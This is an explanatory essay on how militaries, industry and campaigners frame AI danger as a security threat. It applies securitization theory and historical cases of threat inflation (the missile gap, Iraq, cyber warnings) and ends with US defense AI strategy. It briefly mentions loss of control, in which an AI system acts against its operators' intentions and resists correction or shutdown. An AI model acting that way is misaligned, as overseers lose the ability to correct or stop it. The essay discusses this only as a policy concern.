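# How Militaries, Defense Industry and Campaigners Frame AI Danger as a Security Threat

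## What does it mean to turn a risk into a security issue?

Securitization, a term from the study of international politics, is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that warrants measures outside ordinary politics. Scholars coined the term around the end of the Cold War and have since applied it to migration, disease, energy, the climate and, recently, artificial intelligence. Military bodies and their advisers mostly describe AI as an advantage that a rival state may get first. Scientists and campaigners more often describe a danger to everyone. One of their fears is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. They fear this chiefly from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Both groups talk about security, but some of their members want money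 or authority and others want regulation.

### The account of 1998

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its standard form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). The approach took the name Copenhagen School from the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, where Buzan and Wæver worked. Security scholars were then arguing about how far to stretch the word "security" past armies and borders, to poverty, human rights or pollution. The three authors kept the old core of the word, survival, and asked how a danger becomes a security issue in the first place. Their answer, which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) sets out with page references to the book, runs roughly as follows:

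1. A *securitizing actor*, usually someone with standing such as a minister or a member of the military or economic elite, speaks about some development.
2. The actor points to a *referent object*, something with a legitimate claim to survive. Often it is the state, but it can be an industry, a nation's identity or an ecosystem.
3. The actor presents the development as an *existential threat* to that object, so urgent that it must come before everything else.
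4. On that ground the actor claims a right to *extraordinary measures*, steps that ordinary rules or politics would not allow, such as secrecy, emergency powers or bypassed procedures.
5. An *audience*, whose agreement the actor needs, accepts the claim.

The first four steps make up a *securitizing move*, which is all a speech or report can be, however alarming it is. If the fifth step doesn't follow, the move has failed and the issue stays in ordinary politics, where people can bargain over it like any other.

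The theory draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that some utterances do more than describe. A person who says "I do" at a wedding gets married by saying it. Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), had already treated "security" as this kind of utterance. An official who calls a problem a security issue claims a special right to use whatever means will block it. Wæver took this logic from war. A state that loses a war for its existence can no longer pursue any other aim, so winning comes first while the war lasts. Someone who securitizes the economy or the environment likewise puts dealing with the threat ahead of other aims, even if no army is involved.

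The 1998 book also lists three "facilitating conditions" that make success more likely but don't guarantee it. The claim should follow the plot of a security story, with a deadly threat, a point of no return and a way out. The speaker should hold a position of authority. The alleged threat should resemble things that people already regard as dangerous, such as tanks massing at a border. Stritzel (2007) counts these conditions among the theory's central concepts and finds internal tensions in the theory as a whole, the worst of which concerns the fifth step.

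### Who has to agree

In 1995 Wæver wrote that something is a security problem "when the elites declare it to be so". Three years later he and his co-authors wrote that an issue is securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". These claims are hard to reconcile, because the first makes a declaration by elites sufficient and the second also requires the audience to accept it. In their survey of the field, *‘Securitization’ revisited*, Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka report that several critics have made this complaint and note that Wæver has conceded that "audience" needs a better definition.

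The threshold for success is also unclear. The 1998 book says the argument must "gain enough resonance" to make it possible to justify emergency measures, but gives no way to measure resonance. One scholar, Jackson, proposed a change in policy as the sign that a move has worked, but policy changes range from a small budget line to a declaration of martial law.

The most useful revisions to the idea of an audience divide it into different kinds. Salter distinguishes popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own expectations of a convincing claim. Thierry Balzacq and others look for the "enabling audience", the one whose agreement empowers somebody to act. Roe distinguishes moral support from a formal mandate, using the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003 as his case. Tony Blair lacked the public's moral support, but he had a vote in Parliament, which was enough.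 These distinctions matter for AI because a general who wants money for autonomous weapons has to persuade a handful of legislators, while a campaigner who wants a treaty has to persuade many governments.

Balzacq also amends the theory's treatment of context. He prefers what he calls an externalist view, on which the situation exists independently of what speakers say, favors some speakers over others and shapes how audiences understand them. The same warning can therefore succeed in one year and sound absurd in another. On the internalist view, by contrast, calling something a security issue is enough to change the situation. Vuori defends the older speech-act reading and argues that scholars who use it can take context seriously while still holding speakers responsible for what they say.

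These repairs let researchers apply the theory to individual cases, but they don't supply a general threshold. *The Audience in Securitization Theory*, an article from the Israeli institute INSS, still lists the audience first among the parts of the theory that need development. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka observe that researchers have mostly studied securitizing moves that succeeded, which makes securitization look easier than it probably is.

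### Security without speeches

A group of scholars loosely known as the Paris School, including Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans, doubts that speeches are the right thing to study. They study the daily work of police officers, border guards and intelligence analysts. On their account, these professionals form a field with shared interests and tools and a claim to know better than outsiders what is dangerous. The field tends to expand. Migration, asylum, drugs and terrorism end up in the same offices and databases, and officials come to treat them as one continuous problem, though no leader ever declared them so in a speech. Basaran gives the example of waiting zones inside airports, which governments set up through ordinary laws. If governments can introduce security measures this way, the presence or absence of an emergency decree is a poor test of securitization.

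Lene Hansen, in *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011), answers the Paris School on behalf of the Copenhagen School. She argues that audiences accepted some securitizations so often in the past that these became institutions, and nobody needs to repeat the argument for them. Where there was no such acceptance, someone can make the practice public, and the responsible politicians must then defend it or curb it. This answer saves the theory but also weakens it, since almost any silent practice can now be explained by an earlier agreement. The Paris School's point is still useful in practice. A procurement rule or a licensing list for AI chips may do more to make AI a security matter than a minister's speech does, and an observer who reads only speeches will miss it.

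### Threats and risks

The 1998 account fits an imminent enemy attack better than it fits dangers that officials discuss in terms of probabilities, safety margins and monitoring, as they do with floods, epidemics and much of AI. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, distinguishes threat talk from risk talk by what speakers treat as the cause of harm. Threat talk is about direct causes, such as a hostile army, and the natural response is defense. Risk talk is about the conditions that make harm possible, such as a weak dike, which call for long-term precautions to make the thing at risk sturdier.

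*Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation* (Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a tool for comparing countries, which *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) adapted for AI. In the adapted version, threat-based language justifies secrecy and unconstrained action in the name of survival, risk-based language justifies precaution, and in normal politics people trade the issue off against other goods. Corry holds that risk politics is not securitization, while Rhinard and colleagues call it a softer kind. We can speak of threat-based and risk-based *framing* without settling that disagreement. Threat-based framing means naming an adversary and urging urgent defense, while risk-based framing means naming possible harms and urging precaution and regulation.

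Morsut and Rhinard (2025), in *The collective securitisation of climate change*, use three indicators to distinguish security framing from risk framing: the words (existential danger or manageable vulnerability), the people who gain influence (commanders and high officials or technical experts), and the instruments (military tools or assessments and guidelines). They adopted these indicators because looser definitions risk counting any new practice as securitized. In 388 United Nations and European Union documents on climate, they found that the UN started with a risk-based approach, which the EU then took up, and that the EU brought threat language back into the UN from time to time, so the two framings mixed.

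Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 American texts on AI by theme. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up 20.32% of all codings and "militarization" 1.60%. In a 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, the figures were 3.34% and 10.67%. Such counts show what a document is about, but identifying a securitizing move also requires asking who wants what from whom. In their own data, the text with the largest share of "militarization", 43.7%, is a background report by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs legislators without recommending anything.

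Risk-based framing can also do harm. In *Variations of riskification*, Barquet, Morsut and colleagues (2024) studied climate adaptation in four cities in the Netherlands, Sweden and Norway and found that risk management had depoliticized the subject. Experts measured and modeled, and wider social questions were left out. They also worry that presenting dangers as constant and everywhere can justify controls across a whole society, with less public argument than a declared emergency would provoke.

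### Humanity as the thing threatened

Most securitization happens between mid-sized groups, above all states. Buzan and Wæver's *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009) gives their school's two reasons, that such groups easily cast each other as threats and that an audience is hard to find at the global level. The paper then introduces *macrosecuritization* to describe what happens above the middle level, where one large danger organizes many smaller securitizations beneath it. The Cold War is the obvious example. In the AI debate, the referent object at this level is humanity.

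Humanity makes a weak referent object, meaning the thing said to need protection. It has no government to take extraordinary measures on its behalf and no outsider to unite against, whereas nations define their fears in terms of outsiders. Nathan Sears, whose 2023 dissertation Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells draw on, blames rivalry between great powers for the failure of earlier attempts to have threats to humanity treated as security issues.

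The best-known attempt for AI is one sentence long. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The rest of the sentence places that priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Laid against the elements of the theory, it looks like this:

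| Element | In the 2023 statement |
|---|---|
| Securitizing actor | The Center for AI Safety and the signatories |
| Referent object | Humanity, implied by "extinction" |
| Existential threat | AI itself, with no hostile state or person behind it, no probability and no date |
| Extraordinary measures | None; the signatories ask only for "priority" |
| Audience | None named; "global" suggests governments and publics everywhere |
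| Facilitating conditions | Expert standing of the signatories; comparison with two dangers that people already fear |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the sentence as threat-based macrosecuritization, arguing that it names extinction, presses for urgent action and goes beyond ordinary risk management. It is surely macrosecuritization, but the threat-based label is doubtful because the sentence uses "risk" twice, speaks of "mitigating" as a risk manager would, and names no adversary. They class a 2024 statement from Beijing by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, as risk-based, although its signatories also warned of existential risks to humanity. The Beijing signatories did propose a remedy, which was technical research and international governance. The 2023 signatories proposed none, so the classification of their sentence depends heavily on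 how one reads its comparison with nuclear war. States handle nuclear weapons with secrecy and standing emergency powers, whereas they handle pandemics partly that way and partly with clinics and vaccination schedules.

A more cautious reading is that the sentence combines existential stakes with the grammar of risk, and is an incomplete move on the 1998 account because it lacks the fourth step. Its absence probably made it easier for people who favored very different policies to sign the sentence.

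### Why Wæver preferred less security

Wæver wanted fewer issues to be treated as security issues. He called for work on *desecuritization*, which means moving an issue back into ordinary politics or keeping it there. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde later called it the preferred "long-range option".

One of Wæver's reasons is that whoever runs the state can use the security label for selfish ends, and he saw no easy way to prevent this. The usual remedy is to expose the elite's version of security as false and appeal to the people's true interests. Wæver rejected it because he thought every attempt to define those interests objectively had failed.

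Another reason is that the security label favors a particular kind of solution. Wæver's main example was the environment. Security thinking developed around conflicts between opponents, but polluters are not trying to subdue their neighbors. Treating pollution as a security problem encourages centralized state action, which Richard Moss thought unsuited to most environmental problems, and it directs attention to foreigners and away from a country's own emissions. Buzan leaned toward treating the environment as an economic issue, so that producers and tax officials would have to count the damage. This argument applies to some AI risks better than others. An accident with an AI system resembles pollution, while an attack by a rival state using AI is a conflict between opponents. Loss of control falls somewhere in between, since a system that works against its operators' intentions is more like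 an opponent than pollution is.

The Cold War lay behind both reasons. Communist governments in Eastern Europe treated almost any contact between their societies and the West as a danger to the system, which gave them a pretext to suppress it. Western politicians who favored détente tried to remove the pretext by making those governments feel safer. Wæver's slogan for the policy was "less security, more politics!" This way of justifying suppression broke down from within in 1989, when the final crisis came and nobody in the ruling circle wanted to be the one to call for order.

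Desecuritization is harder to perform than securitization because, as Hansen points out, an official who announces that something is no longer a threat is still talking about it in terms of threat. Hansen finds four forms of desecuritization in the case studies. An issue may leave the security agenda while the larger conflict persists, as under détente. A new threat may replace the old one. The parties may resolve the underlying danger and debate what remains through ordinary politics. Or the issue may drop out of discussion, which can leave endangered people unheard.

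That last form points to the main argument against Wæver's preference. Some critics hold that certain dangers, above all climate change, are so grave that only emergency politics will mobilize enough resources in time. The disagreement is over whether ordinary politics is fast and strong enough for the danger in question, and for AI the answer depends on the policy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that the 2023 executive order made developers of large models report on their training and test results, much as drug makers and aircraft builders already must. Such a requirement doesn't need an emergency, but they think a regime in which governments register, monitor and control every AI system above a certain capability would likely need securitization first.

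### Securitized and inflated are different things

The most common complaint from mainstream security scholars is that the Copenhagen scholars do not take real threats seriously. The theory has no step for checking whether a danger exists, and Wæver left it out on purpose. A scholar who judges whether immigrants, for example, "really" threaten a society must either tell frightened people that they are mistaken or join in the alarm, and in both cases stops studying how the alarm works. Leaving the question open does not mean denying the threat. Wæver said explicitly that environmental threats are no less serious for being unintended. This division of labor is defensible, but it means that nobody can use the theory to show that a warning is false. People who say that a danger has "merely" been securitized are misusing the theory.

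Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater, nearer or more certain than the available evidence supports. It varies independently of securitization, which depends on how an audience responds to a claim. Judging whether a claim is inflated means comparing it with the evidence, by criteria that need their own argument. A government can securitize a real threat, such as a foreign army crossing the border, without exaggerating it. Securitization can also fail when the threat is real. The Eastern European regimes of 1989 faced a real threat to their own survival, but their old call to order no longer worked. Large harms can also occur without any securitizing move. Critical Legal Thinking notes that traffic kills many more people a year than terrorism does, yet governments have suspended civil rights only over terrorism.

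The case for invading Iraq in 2003 shows that one audience can accept an inflated threat claim while another rejects it. President Bush persuaded a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein held active, easily deployable weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors found no such stockpile after the invasion. Blair made much the same case in Britain, where Parliament accepted it but the public did not.

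## How can an inflated threat be told from a sound warning?

Scholars usually judge whether a threat is inflated by asking what a hypothetical neutral expert would conclude from the evidence. Thrall and Cramer, in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear* (2009), define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create concern beyond what "a disinterested analysis would justify". Such an analysis can be hard to find in security matters because the people who hold the data often have a stake in the conclusion.

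Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, gives four signs, any one of which is enough to show that a threat is inflated. The first is a claim outside the range that disinterested experts would call plausible. The second is asserting the worst case on a series of largely unrelated questions. The third is a double standard that accepts weak evidence for alarm and rejects strong evidence against it. The fourth is circular reasoning, as when officials cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

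The series of worst cases is the most interesting of these because an outsider can spot it without secret knowledge. If honest errors on four unrelated questions were equally likely to overstate or understate the threat, all four would overstate it only one time in sixteen. But an analyst who assumes the worst out of caution will produce the same pattern, so it does not prove bad faith.

### Why claims run ahead of the evidence

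A government with intelligence about a threat can choose what to release. Kaufmann recounts that in October 2002, shortly before Congress voted on using force against Iraq, the Bush administration published part of an intelligence estimate but withheld forty caveats and dissents. In one of them, the State Department's own intelligence bureau concluded that Iraq did not want certain aluminum tubes for nuclear work. The public could first read the dissents in July 2003, four months after the invasion.

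A second explanation for threat inflation is self-interest. A Cato Institute chapter on the subject argues that an expansive foreign policy benefits a few groups, who advance themselves by promoting threats, while its costs are spread so widely that hardly anyone organizes against it. The interest may be commercial as well as bureaucratic. Greg Thielmann, a former Senate intelligence staffer, points out in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that the government often hires firms to assess foreign missile defenses that the same firms could win contracts to defeat.

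The press and the legislature are supposed to catch exaggeration. More than 30 senators and 100 representatives attended hearings on Iraq between July and October 2002, and by Kaufmann's account none of them questioned the administration's claims about Hussein's intentions or his nuclear program. Kaufmann blames the president's authority and the shock of September 11, among other things. *Militarized Patriotism* (2007) rejects both explanations and instead examines how a majority opposed to the war fell silent in early 2002. Mueller (2018), in *Risk, Reaction, Elite Cues, and Perceived Threat in International Politics*, accepts that fear sells but adds that attempts to sell it do not always succeed.

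The remaining explanation involves no manipulation. Leaders can't read a rival's mind, and many scholars of the realist school think it is reasonable for them to prepare for the worst. On this view, as Thrall and Cramer summarize it, most of what looks like inflation is a disagreement about how likely the worst case is. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, American intelligence analysts in the Cold War believed that an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only mean paying for too much insurance.

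The insurance argument justifies acting on a small probability of attack, but not reporting a large one. If *p* is the probability of an attack, *L* the loss it would cause and *C* the cost of a precaution that would prevent it, the precaution is worth taking whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. When *L* is enormous, a small *p* is enough. If analysts raise *p* to be safe, and the minister who receives their estimate then allows for the size of *L*, the same caution is counted twice. Garthoff notes that the choice between planning for the most likely threat and planning for the most dangerous one belonged to policymakers, and that intelligence officers sometimes made it for them by hedging their estimates toward the worst case.

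The argument also leaves out the harm an overestimate can do beyond wasting money. An overestimate can start a war, as it did in Iraq. It can also lead to a military buildup that frightens the other side into building up too, a possibility that Garthoff says American estimators almost never considered.

### The bombers and missiles that were not there

In the summer of 1955 the Soviet Union flew its new heavy bomber, the Bison, past foreign observers at an air display near Moscow. The observers counted about twenty, but the same ten aircraft seem to have flown past twice in different formations. Analysts assumed that only part of a fleet can fly on a given day, so they inferred a total of up to forty. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the ten were probably the only Bisons then in existence.

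Analysts also assumed that the Soviets wanted a large force of intercontinental bombers like the American one. From 1955 to 1957 they projected 700 to 800 heavy bombers, then lowered the figures after studying U-2 spy plane photographs and the aircraft factories. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written for the White House staff, compares two estimates of Soviet heavy bombers and tankers for 1960. The 1957 estimate was 400 to 600, and the 1958 estimate was 100 to 200.

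Fear of a "bomber gap" helped the US Air Force get more money. In June 1956 General Curtis LeMay, who commanded its strategic bombers, asked for $3.8 billion a year on top of an allotment of $5 billion, much of it for B-52 bombers at $8 million each, according to *Strategic U.S. Bombers*, a report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. Ten days later the Defense Secretary, Charles Wilson, called the Senate's push for more Air Force money "phony" and told reporters that the Soviet Bison bomber was far inferior to the B-52, according to *Extra Money Held Unnecessary*, also in Papers Past. The Senate still voted to give the Air Force nearly $1 billion more than the administration wanted.

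By 1958 a "missile gap" had replaced the bomber gap. The Soviets had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. Fred Kaplan, a historian of nuclear strategy, said on the JFK Library panel *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* that analysts explained the missing bombers by supposing that the Soviets were building missiles instead, and that the feared number stayed at 500.

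Garthoff gives most of the forecasts and counts below. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) supplies the forecast of February 1960.

| Soviet weapon | Forecast | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers | 700–800 (made 1955–57) | Never more than 150, plus 50 tankers |
| ICBMs, mid-1961 | Up to 500 (made December 1957) | 4 |
| ICBM launchers, mid-1961 | 140–200 (made February 1960) | 4 |
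| ICBMs, mid-1964 | Up to 950 (Air Force, December 1960) | About 209 |
| Medium bombers | About 700 by 1958 (made 1954–57) | More than twice as many by 1960 |
| Medium- and intermediate-range missile launchers | 250 by mid-1961, then level (made 1960) | 709 in 1964 |

The last two rows show that American estimators greatly overstated the weapons that could reach the United States but greatly understated those aimed at Europe and Asia. Garthoff argues that they projected their own priorities onto Soviet planners, who saw the American bases around their borders as an urgent problem. An Air Force that wanted intercontinental bombers and missiles had reason to overstate the Soviet intercontinental threat, but nothing obvious to gain from understating the threat to Europe and Asia, so self-interest explains at most part of the pattern.

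The Air Force held on to high estimates of the Soviet missile force. When Soviet engineers stopped testing their ICBM for a long stretch in 1958 and 1959, the CIA, Army and Navy suspected technical trouble, but the Air Force concluded that testing had gone well and deployment was under way. When U-2 flights found no missile sites, Air Force analysts replied that the missiles could be in places the planes had not yet photographed, as Day recounts in *Of myths and missiles*. Almost no evidence short of complete photographic coverage can disprove an argument of this kind.

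In September 1961, using evidence from satellites, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25, which was still too high. The CIA concluded that the Soviets had decided in 1958 to build only a few of their clumsy first missiles and wait for a better model. The Air Force still dissented, arguing for a higher number.

The Army and Navy had been closer to the truth throughout, but they also had a stake in the matter. According to a third report in Papers Past, all three services were competing for money in 1956, each claiming that national defense required its plan for expansion. A low count of Soviet bombers and missiles suited any service that did not want the budget to go to the Air Force.

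Politicians also benefited. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and narrowly won the presidency. On a White House tape played at a JFK Library panel, his Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, calls the gap a myth created by "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon". Kennedy jokes that he was one of those who spread it. McNamara's description probably fits most of the people who did. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages while threatening the West over Berlin. Tim Naftali, another panelist, asks how a president without good intelligence could safely have called this a bluff.

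The CIA's 1957 forecast of Soviet missiles was badly wrong but not much inflated, because it claimed little more certainty than the analysts felt. The agency admitted that its evidence was inadequate and said it would have preferred to give no numbers, but defense planners needed them. Officials introduced a subtler distortion when they repeated the forecast. Thielmann points out that they compared the missiles the Soviets *could* build with those the United States *planned* to build. In January 1960, Thomas Gates became the first Defense Secretary to tell Congress that he was now reporting what the Soviets probably would do.

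### Which claims about Iraq could outsiders check?

Iraq differs from the missile gap because good evidence existed before the decision to invade, at least on the most frightening claim, that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program and might soon have a bomb. A country that makes its own bomb fuel needs large, fixed plants to enrich uranium, which inspectors can find. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had dismantled Iraq's plants after the 1991 Gulf War. Its inspectors returned from December 2002 to March 2003. By early March they had visited 141 sites and reported "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived program. Kaufmann describes what outsiders could establish about the two main pieces of evidence offered for the claim.

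The first exhibit was the aluminum tubes, which officials described as suitable only for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The IAEA and independent experts replied that Iraq had given up that alloy for centrifuges before 1991, that the coating suited rockets, and that 120,000 tubes were far too many for enrichment but about right for artillery. The second was a story, based on forged papers, that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. One of the papers bore the signature of a minister who had left office eleven years earlier. The CIA looked into the story in February 2002 and told the White House that it was not credible, but President Bush used it in his State of the Union address in January 2003.

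Before the war, no outsider could have disproved the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory for making them can be small and mobile, and Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years. It had owned such weapons before 1991, and many experts thought in 2002 that it probably still had some. The search after the war found none. Bush and his officials inflated the threat by claiming certainty. Bush stated as a fact that Iraq possessed these weapons, while a Defense Intelligence Agency report in circulation at the time found "no reliable information" on whether Iraq was making or storing chemical ones. Donald Rumsfeld, then Defense Secretary, said on television that he knew where the weapons were.

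Hussein's intentions were the hardest thing to check. Kaufmann ranks the nuclear claim as the most important part of the case for war, but thinks the administration probably could not have won public support without also changing the argument about what Hussein meant to do. Until 2002, Americans had argued about whether the United States could stop Iraq from attacking its neighbors, and most experts thought it could. The administration raised a different question instead of trying to win that argument. It asked whether Hussein would attack Americans directly. Kaufmann explains the move with Kenneth Arrow and William Riker's work on voting, in which a side that keeps losing on one issue can win by shifting attention to a second issue that divides the majority. People who had supported containment in the Persian Gulf could be won over without changing their minds about it if they came to care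 more about terrorism. Support for an invasion rose from about 50 percent in August 2002 to 66 percent in March 2003.

### The digital Pearl Harbor

Winn Schwartau, a security writer, warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" in 1991. In October 2012, Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" in which attackers might derail trains, poison water supplies and shut down the power grid. He was then asking Congress to pass a cybersecurity bill that the Senate had blocked in August and would block again in November.

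Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009), in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, identify three patterns in how people talk about cyber threats. In the first, hypersecuritization, speakers describe failures that spread from computer networks to banks, power stations and armies until a whole society breaks down. No such disaster has happened, so they draw their evidence from historical events such as Pearl Harbor. In the second, speakers link the large danger to small, familiar ones, such as a stolen credit card number. In the third, technification, they present the subject as one for experts, whose judgments then seem politically neutral. These patterns make a claim hard to contest because the disaster is hypothetical, the everyday evidence is real but concerns something else, and only specialists feel entitled to object. Finding the patterns in a warning does not show whether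 the disaster it describes is likely.

Brito and Watkins did make that judgment in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (2011). Starting from Thrall and Cramer's definition, they examined two influential texts: a 2008 report by a commission of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and *Cyber War* (2010) by Richard Clarke, a former White House official, and Robert Knake. In the book's central scenario, an attack kills thousands of Americans within fifteen minutes. Brito and Watkins found little in either text that a reader could verify. They also objected that such warnings group vandalism, theft and spying with war, which makes evidence of the common dangers seem to support the rare one. They compared the debate to the one before the Iraq war and feared the growth of a "cyber-industrial complex" of agencies and contractors that benefit from the alarm.

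Fifteen years later, both sides have some evidence in their favor. No known cyberattack has killed thousands of people or disabled a country in an afternoon. But hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours in December 2015, and in 2017 the Russian malware NotPetya spread from Ukraine around the world and caused damage that the White House estimated at more than $10 billion. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had maintained access to the networks of US infrastructure operators, in some cases for at least five years, apparently to cause disruption in a future conflict. The vulnerability that Clarke and Panetta described was real, and the 2011 complaint that nobody had shown public evidence for it is now much weaker. Their warning of a single devastating attack remains unsupported, and it drew attention away from the slow and costly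 damage that did occur.

### A warning that officials discounted

Clarke had been right about a different danger ten years earlier. In January 2001, as the White House's coordinator for counterterrorism, he wrote to Condoleezza Rice, the new national security adviser, that the government's most senior officials urgently needed to meet about al-Qaeda. Those officials first met about it on September 4. The *9/11 Commission Report* (2004), from the official inquiry into the attacks, describes the warnings in between. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, later told the commission that "the system was blinking red" that summer. On August 6 the CIA gave the president a brief headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US", which mentioned signs of preparation for hijackings. On September 11 al-Qaeda's hijackers killed almost 3,000 people.

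Agencies did issue alerts, and most of the reports pointed to targets overseas. But the commission records that Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, questioned the intelligence and wondered whether bin Laden was only testing American reactions. Suspecting a bluff was the wrong response here, though it would have been right with Khrushchev in 1960. A year later Wolfowitz had no such doubts about Iraq. According to Kaufmann, he pressed two FBI agents to concede that they could not *disprove* a meeting in Prague between one of the hijackers and an Iraqi agent.

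Clarke's warnings were sound, though they had several features that make people suspicious. He ran the office that would gain influence if others believed him, his evidence was secret, and he could not name a date or place.

### What hindsight does to the record

People who know how an event turned out overestimate how foreseeable it was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some of them had first read that a particular outcome had happened. Whichever outcome they had read about, they rated it as more probable than other readers did, and they mostly did not notice that the information had influenced them.

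Hindsight distorts how we judge both sound warnings and inflated threats. The August 6 brief looks unmistakable after September 11 because we no longer see the mass of other reports around it. The missile forecasts look absurd because we have known since 1961 about the four missiles. Thrall and Cramer report the realist objection that an estimate can prove too high and still have been reasonable and sincere at the time. A fair judgment therefore depends on what the claimant knew when making the claim. By that standard, the CIA's 1957 missile forecast is easier to defend than its error of more than a hundredfold suggests, but the Niger story is not.

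Warnings stated as probabilities are also hard to check. Someone who gives an attack a 10 percent chance in a given year expects no attack nine times out of ten, so neither a quiet year nor an attack would show whether the estimate was right. Testing it would take a long run of forecasts, and catastrophes are too rare to provide one.

A warning can also prevent the thing it warns of. In the 1970s and 1980s scientists warned that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators were destroying the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and most people never saw a disaster. *What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer if Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) Had Not Been Regulated?* (Newman et al., 2009) simulated a world without the agreement and found that about two thirds of the ozone would have disappeared by 2065. The case of the "millennium bug" is less clear. Programmers had stored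 years as two digits, and Americans spent roughly $100 billion preparing computers for the change to 2000. Very little broke, but the same was true in several countries that had spent far less. This suggests that some of the money was wasted, though those countries also depended less on old computers and benefited from repairs made elsewhere.

Anyone whose prediction fails can claim to have averted a disaster, so they should have to show how their actions prevented it and that those actions came early enough to do so. In the case of the missile gap, the American buildup came too late. According to the CIA, the Soviets chose a small first force in 1958, well before Kennedy expanded the American one.

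### Five questions to ask of a warning

The cases suggest five questions that an outsider can put to a warning before knowing how things will turn out.

1. **Who gains if people believe the claim?** The Air Force's high figures supported its budget requests. An interest is a reason to look harder at the evidence.
2. **Can outsiders check the evidence?** The IAEA could test the story about the tubes. Almost nobody could test the commission's claims about cyberattacks in 2008.
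3. **Does the claim state amounts and dates that could prove wrong?** "500 missiles by mid-1961" does. Vice President Dick Cheney's statement that Hussein would acquire nuclear weapons "fairly soon" does not.
4. **Does the remedy follow from the threat?** Dozens of countries had chemical or biological weapons or could soon make them, so invading one of them could do little to protect Americans from such weapons in general.
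5. **Did the claimant revise the claim when evidence came in?** The CIA cut its missile estimate within months of getting good photographs. White House officials were still telling the Niger story almost a year after the CIA had rejected it.

| | Missile gap, 1957–61 | Iraq's nuclear program, 2002–03 | Cyber Pearl Harbor, 2008–12 | Al-Qaeda, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains | Air Force, Democratic candidates | Officials who already wanted war, Iraqi exiles | Security agencies, contractors | Clarke's office, the CIA |
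| Outside checks | Very few before satellites | Yes, by inspectors | Few | None in public |
| Amounts and dates | Yes | Hardly any | No | A likely method, but no date or place |
| Remedy fits | Protecting bases, yes; adding missiles, less clearly | No, since inspections were working | In part | Yes |
| Revision | CIA yes, Air Force slowly | No | Mixed | Warnings grew with the reports |

The questions measure how much reason people have to trust a claim when they cannot see the evidence for themselves. That is worth knowing, but people may have little reason to trust a claim that is true, and the answers don't add up to a score. The al-Qaeda warning was true, but it does badly on the first two questions and only moderately on the third. The missile forecast does well on the third question, although it was off by a factor of more than a hundred. Its precision was still useful, because it could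 be checked against photographs, which showed it was wrong.

The remedy question is especially easy to misuse, because a proposal can be self-serving or useless even when the danger is real. Al-Qaeda was a serious threat in 2002, but invading Iraq was a poor response to it. Some warnings about AI concern dangers that would give no partial evidence before arriving in full. The last question helps little with these, because there would be no new evidence on which to revise the warning.

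Another weakness of the test is that its five questions come from the same cases that fill the table, all of them American and well known, so their good fit there proves little. Warnings that were modest, correct and heeded rarely get a history written about them, so nobody knows how many would have failed on two or three of the questions.

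## What do militaries say is dangerous about AI?

The US Department of Defense has been publishing AI strategies since 2019, and the danger it most often puts first is that it will adopt AI too slowly. Officials fear that a rival will make better military use of AI and that American forces will lose advantages they have long relied on. They have also written about systems that break down, are hacked or behave unexpectedly. The first strategy devoted a whole chapter to those risks, but the January 2026 strategy covers them in two words, "imperfect alignment", which the defense secretary ranked below the risk of moving too slowly.

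### China, Russia and a chapter on safety

In a February 2019 summary of its first AI strategy, the US Department of Defense wrote that Chinese and Russian investments in military AI "threaten to erode our technological and operational advantages" and to destabilize the international order. It also warned that failure to adopt AI would leave the United States with obsolete systems, weaker alliances, less access to markets, a lower standard of living and growing pressure on free societies. Patrick Shanahan, then the deputy defense secretary, had approved the full, classified strategy in June 2018, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019).

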